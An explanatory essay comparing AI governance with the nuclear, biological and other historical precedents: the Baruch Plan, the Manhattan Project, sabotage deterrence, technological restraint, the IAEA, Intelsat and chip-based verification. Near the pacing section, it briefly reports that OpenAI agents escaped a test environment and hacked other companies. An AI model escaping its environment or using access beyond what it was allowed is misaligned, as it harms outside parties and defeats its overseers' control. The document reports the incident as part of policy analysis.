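Under the scheme, countries could still run nuclear power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", meaning mixed with another form of the element so that it would not explode. The scheme needed a way to separate safe uses from dangerous ones, but denaturing does not work reliably. Soon after the report came out, other scientists criticised the committee for depending on it.

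AI has no clear line of this kind either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. The problem remains in 2026, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it.

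President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. His plan removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, provided for swift punishment of violators, and left mining to private companies. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources. Williams (2005) recounts that on 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

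Under the survey, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its atomic progress before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that these were the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep negotiating. The Soviet counterproposal would instead have had the United States disarm first, because it required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months and left each country to punish violations under its own laws.

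Neither government had much reason to give way. American officials believed their monopoly would last for years, and they wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Stalin fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945. He expected to catch up, distrusted a United Nations full of American allies, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped it bomb Soviet plants.

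Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) draw the general lesson that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead. The lesson depends on one country being ahead and the others hoping to catch up. American companies make the leading models in 2026, so Chinese leaders might well see a treaty that froze AI at its present level much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. They might accept a treaty that left them room to catch up or gave them something valuable at every stage.

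### How long radical ideas stayed respectable

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the talks got as far as they did. A government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon officially proposed to give it up. They attribute this to two conditions, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. The war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and countries were already setting up new international bodies. Atomic scientists used their great prestige to campaign for international control.

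The technology clearly mattered, because the war had discredited diplomacy for every weapon, yet no other weapon attracted such proposals for international control in the 1940s. It is harder to tell how much the crisis added, and the authors warn that the whole episode is a single observation. They suggest aviation as the next best comparison, since some people proposed placing it under international control between 1920 and 1945. If those proposals came closest to adoption just after a war or a scare, that would support the claim about crises.

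Public support for international control was broad but shallow. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many people against international control before the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had finished its report. So few people had known about the bomb before August 1945 that serious planning started late, and the most detailed plan arrived when support was already falling. People who want an ambitious agreement on AI would do better to draft it before a crisis than during one.

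No AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has happened, yet radical proposals are receiving attention. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. This suggests that a disruptive technology can start a serious debate without such a disaster. It doesn't show that the technology alone would be enough to produce a treaty, because companies made these commitments, whereas the 1946 negotiations were between governments.

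LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The events of 1946 give this argument some support. While diplomats negotiated over the bomb, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think this fight divided opinion on international control along party lines and took up the time of the scientists campaigning for it.

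### Should a government race?

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Advocates of a national AI project can reasonably say that money, priority and parallel approaches turned a stalled idea into a weapon. The American atomic programme drifted for three years under a weak committee and spent only about $15 million. After Groves took over in September 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years. The Army built a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, even though they needed different fuels, factories and designs, so that the failure of one would not end the programme. Both were completed, and the Army dropped them three days apart.

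The Manhattan Project gave fission research money and political commitment that it had lacked, but AI research in 2026 already has money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some of the world's most powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Companies also own the models and employ the people who make them. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post compares the Manhattan Project, which the federal government owned, with the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI programme, which draws on the resources of technology companies. It describes the American state as having gone from owner to tenant. A government could still start a national project to add security or take control, but those reasons differ from the ones that applied in 1942.

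Other writers draw the opposite lesson from the same project, because Germany, its main rival, had dropped out. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) points out that Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, before the American one reached full speed. German advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American programme therefore did not deter a German bomb, and it made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

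Ord defends the decision to race as reasonable given what people knew at the time. Germany had started early, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a bomb too. But he is puzzled that the Americans and British did so little spying on the German project until late in the war. Better intelligence might have shown them that they were racing alone. Before a government copies the Manhattan Project, it should find out whether its rival is making the same effort. In AI, the competition between companies is visible in the models they release. The commission's recommendation, however, depends on whether the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt to reach AGI first, which is much harder for an outsider to know.

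Otto Frisch, who with Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that launched the British atomic bomb programme, said he continued because the idea was fairly obvious and some German had very probably had it too. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that AI developers use similar arguments and infers that they will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. This inference is sound only if developers do not check, or do not care, whether the rival they fear is really close.

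Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies, including the Manhattan Project framing, misdirect AI policy. On her account, the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave it less time. She also points out that a bomb does harm only when a government decides to use it, while AI does harm through the people who misuse a model after its release. She keeps one part of the comparison, between an American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company, who can make a release decision that eventually affects millions of people. Companies were still making such decisions in April 2026, when Anthropic itself decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview.

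Tooze (2026) distrusts the comparison for another reason. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that people choose stories that ended tolerably, and that the ending reassures them even if they never mention it. In a column for Caixin (2026), he adds that AI came out of the private sector, from search engines and advertising, so comparing it to the heroic image of Los Alamos makes the present look better than it is.

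### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues drew on mutual assured destruction and reached nearly the opposite of the commission's advice. During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that a similar standoff already exists in AI and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, it may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or it may succeed, which threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first, with anything from a cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data centre. A state that expects this will not try for dominance. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AGI would invite sabotage that could stop it.

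The comparison overlooks that nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that has happened, while sabotage would have to come before the danger is certain. A closer precedent is the 1945–1949 debate over preventive war, in which several American generals and writers wanted to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never tried. The public was tired of war, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. It also did not know where the Soviet plants were and thought the Soviet bomb was years away. The last two reasons are the most relevant to AI, because a saboteur has to know where and when to strike.

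Allied sabotage did succeed once, against the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's reactors. The plant was a good target because the Germans had ruled out carbon and had no other way to slow neutrons. AI also depends on a scarce input, advanced chips, which companies concentrate in data centres that are hard to hide. A saboteur in 2026 would therefore find targets more easily than American planners could in 1947.

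Knowing when to strike is much harder. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if a project succeeded. It puts the chance that success is near at *q* and the chance that sabotage would stop the project at *s*, and it expects to lose *c* units to retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when *q* × *s* × 100 is greater than *c*. If *s* is 50% and *c* is 10, the rival attacks once it puts *q* above 20%. Sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 5 units if *q* were 10%, and 20 units if it were 40%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the decision depends on *q*, which the rival may misjudge. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not estimate precisely how far progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and could easily attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

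Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. He describes three ways to avert an attack: protecting data centres, which lowers *s*; threatening retaliation, which raises *c*; and offering openness or a share of the technology, which lowers *q* or the expected loss. Protecting data centres also weakens the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, since a state with well-protected data centres has less to fear from racing. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Openness has neither drawback, and Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend more transparency about data centres.

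Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous time, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because developers under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on companies and states staying open while they race. But in the atomic race, physicists censored their own results before any government told them to.

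James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, questions how much a country would lose by falling behind in AI. He argues that AGI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or reliably block its missiles, because the rival can use decoys, vary its plans and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear power would survive another country's lead in AI and would have less reason to race or to sabotage. But nobody can test such an attack in advance, so leaders who doubt Fearon's argument may act as though it were false.

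## Has a technology people wanted ever been held back?

Leaders who race to build AGI, or who consider sabotaging a rival's project, usually assume that somebody will build it whatever they do. This assumption rests on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and societies have to adapt to it. The crude version of this idea is easy to dismiss, because people do turn some technologies down.

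Allan Dafoe gave the idea a better foundation in 2015 by explaining it through competition. Any group can refuse a technology, but if it brings wealth or military strength, the groups that adopt it will tend to outgrow or conquer those that don't. Others will copy the adopters to avoid that fate, and eventually the technology will be everywhere, even if most people would rather have done without it. The mechanism works over long periods and large areas, and only where competition is fierce. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms for about 250 years while the country was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, but they began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

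The theory therefore allows for restraint where competition is weak, where a technology gives its owner little advantage, or where all rivals hold back together. A counterexample would be a technology that rivals under strong competitive pressure wanted and could have built, but did not build for a long time.

### Collecting counterexamples

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses are valuable and that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed. They include nuclear energy, fracking, recreational drugs and human cloning. In one of her examples, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace counts a delay as restraint even if the technology eventually arrives.

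The legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses a stricter definition in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022): a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Many of his examples don't fit that definition. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear weapons programmes are better candidates, since states started or considered 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most. Maas also has a longer list of about 160 cases, many of which he says need much more investigation.

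AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* sets the most demanding test. An actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology, and must have passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, summarises the three cases Jeffrey Heninger investigated for the project.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
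|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and politicians responded |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but not for delay |

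Much of this value would have gone to the world rather than to whoever had to act. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of the project's lessons, Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A company that finished its COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned much more.

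Geoengineering meets this test more easily. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more, so one country could gain by acting alone. But the costs of global warming are not yet very high, and the temptation to use geoengineering will grow as they rise.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that commercial incentives alone don't determine whether a technology is adopted. Korzekwa estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, yet safety rules there have made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Italy banned nuclear power, while neighbouring France built dozens of reactors. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Once regulation and protest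 slowed construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places, which further discouraged construction.

None of the three would have given one army an advantage over another, so they leave the military half of Dafoe's argument untested.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later a simpler method let many laboratories make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new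 resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

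Biologists had a personal reason to be cautious, since they and their staff would have caught any infection first. They lost little by waiting, because their rivals were waiting too and nobody had a product to sell. The first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached the American market only in the 1980s. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, because scientists gain little from results they keep secret. In 1977 a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Colleagues talked, the team destroyed its material, and the journal *Science* reported the breach.

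Katja Grace studied Asilomar for MIRI in 2015 and found that the dangers were relatively immediate. The scientists were deciding about experiments they could have done that year, so the episode provides little evidence about how people would act on a danger decades away. That limitation was serious for AI strategists in 2015 but matters less in 2026, when developers are also deciding about systems they could build within months.

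### Edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. A method called CRISPR made it practical after 2012. In 2015 a group of scientists that again included Berg discouraged any attempt to use it in patients. That December an international summit said such use would be irresponsible until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited it.

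In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had forged his ethics approval, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The story broke because a journalist found documents about the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had heard about He's plans but had not publicly warned about them.

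Grace considers germline editing a notable example because hardly anyone in any country pursues it, even though it would make a country more competitive and governments have no explicit agreement against it. The competitive advantage is doubtful, because intelligence and similar traits depend on thousands of genetic variants and any benefit would take a generation to reach the workforce. Editing also adds little for most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease, since they can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Countries have therefore given up little by abstaining, and apart from He Jiankui's experiment the restraint held for the ten years after 2015. It will be harder to maintain if investors fund the work. In late 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

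### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker enemies. The United States was giving up something it barely wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but provides no inspectors to check compliance.

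The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine developer, ran much of the work, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for more than a decade about whether to believe them. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

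The superpowers' choices fit Dafoe's theory quite well, since the United States gave up biological weapons after seeing little military value in them, while the Soviet Union saw more and kept them. Later events fit less well. The United States abstained for two decades without visible loss, even though the Soviet Union was cheating on a huge scale. When the United States learned of the cheating, it did not restart its own programme.

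### Were these real sacrifices?

A determinist can explain much of this record by saying that the technologies were not worth having. Some of Maas's cases fit this explanation. Edward Teller's bomb, planned to be about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, but it had no obvious target. The limits of early twentieth-century batteries would have given American drivers reason enough to abandon electric cars, though Maas suggests they did so because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited to touring.

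Maas answers that this explanation comes too easily in hindsight. When a state turns down a weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Settling a particular case requires finding out what the decision-makers expected at the time. Nixon's advisers expected little from germ weapons, so the American decision is a poor example of a state giving up something it valued. Italy's rejection of nuclear power is a better example, because voters could see it working in France.

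Another objection is that restraint only delays a technology. Most determinists would accept that a technology can be delayed for decades, so examples of delay do little to refute them. But Grace thinks people wrongly treat any pressure to build a technology as unlimited, and so dismiss temporary pauses as worthless. A delay only has to be long enough for what people need to do with it, and seven months was enough for biologists to agree on containment rules.

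Maas also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones states declined to build. This is probably true, but the three collections can't show how common it is. Their compilers selected on the outcome, choosing cases because someone held back, and none of them counted the technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

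### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The signatories argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to Dafoe's mechanism.

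A company will sometimes pause development unilaterally after one of its systems fails. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a brief pause after an accident sets a company back far less than letting competitors get ahead for good.

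Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, followed by coordination among democracies and finally with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

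People on each side have chosen precedents that suit them:

- Amodei cites bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.
- Laura Weidinger, who signed the July letter, compares AI to electricity, as a reason to be deliberate about how it enters the world.
- Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example, and notes that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.
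- A critic of arms control with China, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank (NIPP (2026)), cites German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on nuclear arms control.
- An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

The biologists' example offers some hope that AI researchers will be motivated to hold back, since in both fields the people doing the research raised the alarm. But holding back would cost AI companies much more, because they earn money from every model on the way to AGI, while biologists in 1974 had nothing to sell. *Paths Untaken* names several things that helped past actors hold back, including a long wait before any profit, a single institution in control, and public aversion. All are weak or absent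 in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also warns that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Dafoe's mechanism here favours safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic gets this influence partly by racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. Whether that trade is good depends on the quality of the practices rivals copy, which Mowshowitz considers woefully inadequate.

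Violations of limits on AI would be harder to see than violations in nuclear power. Korzekwa points out that a half-built reactor is obvious, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Embedded evaluators would help, because He's project and Biopreparat both stayed hidden while many insiders knew about them but had no duty to tell outsiders. But evaluators can only work where a company or government lets them in. NIPP's critic expects China to sign an agreement and break it while American courts hold American companies to it. The Soviet biological programme shows that a state can secretly break an agreement for many years. The programme gained the Soviet Union little, but a state that secretly kept improving its AI might gain a great deal.

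The proposals also differ in how much time they would provide. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period he proposes would provide much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Developers would keep working with their previous model during each wait, so successive waits would largely overlap. Anthropic's first step, an experimental 14-day wait, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company continued the practice.

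Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing. Nixon did something similar when he gave up biological weapons three years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union took advantage of it. The United States could tolerate the cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that paused AI first would need similar protection, or a way to discover cheating much sooner than the United States did, in 1989.

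Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a reason to act early. Inventing a technology takes capital, skilled people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules seldom have all four. Copying an existing technology is much easier, because the designs are available and the benefits are clear. If that holds for AI, slowing the few companies at the frontier would also slow many of the countries that copy them. China would be the hardest to slow this way, because it develops strong models of its own.

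## Which earlier rules and institutions could serve as models for AI?

If governments or companies agree to limit AI, they will need rules, someone to administer them and a way to detect violations. Many people would copy these from the way an earlier technology was governed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others want the openness of the early internet, or a moratorium like the one on recombinant DNA. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) examines four technologies that influential people were already proposing as models, and asks when each would suit AI.

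### A different model for each kind of AI

Vermeer compares the four technologies on traits that affect how governments can control them.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
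| Physical parts that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical inputs that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, governments can pay for early research and leave most of the rules to engineers, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on norms with the help of bodies they trusted, and warns against the way the United States handled encryption.

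The nuclear and internet models have both had successes. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. The American government funded internet research, became an early customer and in 1995 handed the main network to private companies. It also gave up some influence, and the engineers who set internet standards once refused its request to change them to make messages easier for officials to intercept.

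The US government's attempt to control encryption went badly. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research, and told an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would break arms-export law. After a public outcry the agency talked to academics, and in 1979 the two sides began to work out a limited system of review. But the government went on treating strong encryption as a munition while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. It dropped most of the export controls a few years after a critical National Academies report in 1996. By then American software companies had lost sales abroad, and the foreign users who most worried the NSA had found strong encryption anyway. Some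 products still carried a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, which was causing security flaws as late as 2023.

Vermeer's advice for cheap and dangerous AI does not follow from the table. If anyone could build a dangerous model on ordinary computers, the closest match would be encryption, which also has serious risks, low barriers and nothing physical to control. Yet Vermeer recommends the genetic engineering model because the encryption controls failed. That is sensible, but it means that the closest match helps a government identify its problem but does little to help solve it. Genetic engineers also had advantages that AI developers would lack. They work with cell cultures and patients, which strict laws already covered, and in the 1970s they were a fairly small community that agreed the risks were real.

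AI can also fit two of the descriptions at once. Training the largest models takes buildings full of advanced chips, which resembles the nuclear case. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so the model becomes cheap to use and hard to control once its weights leak or its developer publishes them. Nuclear-style rules would have to work before then.

### What the atomic energy agency can and cannot do

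The IAEA, founded in 1957, mainly checks that countries with nuclear power are not making bombs. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. They count and weigh containers, seal them and leave cameras running. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could become a weapon. This work cost about $150 million in 2022, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

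For its first decades, the agency inspected almost only sites that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to inspected ones, and inspectors learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators who designed the system around 1970 had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that few countries could master every step of production, and that no government would let inspectors roam freely. After Iraq, the agency negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites. Each country had to ratify its own protocol, and many still have not. An AI agency that visited only registered data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

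The IAEA also writes safety standards for reactors and radioactive materials. Countries are mostly free to ignore them, although many build them into national law. Setting standards would be the easiest IAEA function to copy for AI, because it requires neither access to secrets nor a treaty that binds rivals. For the same reason, it would do the least to restrain a determined rival.

Enforcement is the weakest part. The agency can withdraw technical help, suspend a member and report it to the UN Security Council, but other governments decide what happens next, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties. Inspections in the 1990s succeeded in revealing that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but the country still built the bomb. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria, four years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. *Emerging Technology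 Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away its programme had not succeeded by late 2026. It also notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that the year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

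Countries accepted inspection partly because they got help with civilian nuclear power in return. Vermeer thinks an "IAEA for AI" should likewise assure countries that they can benefit from AI without building their own laboratories. But the American programme that spread reactors and training in the 1950s probably also helped weapons spread. AI may be easier to share safely, because a country can use a model over the internet without holding the weights, whereas running a reactor requires having nuclear material on its soil. The supplier can switch off that access in a day, though, so a cautious government might still want its own model.

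### A shared system with one leader

Countries could build AGI together instead of building it separately under the supervision of an inspectorate. In 2025 Forethought suggested that such a project could follow the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network for telephone and television.

The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement, and its first satellite was in orbit within eight months. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States 61% of the votes. Comsat, a private American company, managed the system. The United States could block any decision, but it needed some votes from other members to make important ones. The members promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, when Intelsat had more than 80 members,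 and limited any one country to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would give up its advantage first. Intelsat dealt with this problem by letting the leading country keep control at the start. Other countries joined because they received a service immediately and a larger say later. The founders also set Intelsat up quickly by postponing the hardest questions.

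However, satellite telephony suited such a bargain unusually well. Each new member made the network more useful to the United States by adding people to call, whereas an AGI would be just as useful to its owner if nobody else joined. The United States needs some allies for AI, since a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the chips. Those allies could ask for a share in return, but countries with nothing to offer would depend on American goodwill.

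The promise to renegotiate is also harder to believe for AGI. By 1973 the United States had little to fear from losing its majority in a telephone network, but a country that controlled the first AGI might have become so powerful that nobody could make it keep the promise. The Soviet Union, the main rival, also stayed out of Intelsat at first. It founded a competing network in 1971 and joined Intelsat only twenty years later. Even allies resented American control. In the 1970s the United States would launch a French and German satellite only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat, and this helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane.

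### Counting chips instead of uranium

Whichever institution rivals choose, each will want to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. Baker studied how countries had checked compliance with nuclear treaties and asked whether similar methods could work for AI. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

The treaties fall into three groups. The first keeps civilian nuclear material in civilian use, which inspectors and cameras check. The second covers the numbers of American and Soviet missiles, which were checked by satellites and later by inspectors. The third bans nuclear tests, and about 300 stations around the world monitor for explosions and sample the air. Baker found that the strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors had several.

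That record is encouraging but thin, because the strongest systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts, a system with an even chance of catching each would still catch all three one time in eight. The count also leaves out violations that nobody discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, since a country that builds a bomb to deter its enemies usually wants them to know about it. A country with a secret AI model may have no such reason to reveal it.

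Baker considers rules on training very large AI models, for example that a developer must stop if a model's hacking ability passes a set level. The chips would help to check compliance, perhaps by keeping a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the logging devices were intact, much as they now check containers of uranium.

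Baker then takes each likely obstacle and looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as serious. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Companies will fear that inspections could expose their secrets, but countries have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than inspecting nuclear plants.

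The argument depends on somebody developing, in advance, chip-based methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and are affordable. In 2023 these were still a research problem. Baker also concedes that countries accepted nuclear inspection after they had seen what the weapons could do, and that many of the dangers of AI were more speculative. Governments that felt less threatened would tolerate less intrusion.

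Chips are in one way easier to track than uranium, because so few companies can make the best ones. In other ways the likeness fails:

- **Traces.** Enriching uranium scatters particles that an inspector can pick up with a cloth, sometimes long afterwards. Baker knows of nothing similar that an AI training run leaves behind.
- **Use.** A nuclear inspector mostly needs to know how much material there is and where it is. An AI inspector may need to know what calculation the chips performed, and nuclear inspectors have no experience of that.
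- **Copying.** If someone steals uranium, the store is short by that amount. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there and the accounts still balance.
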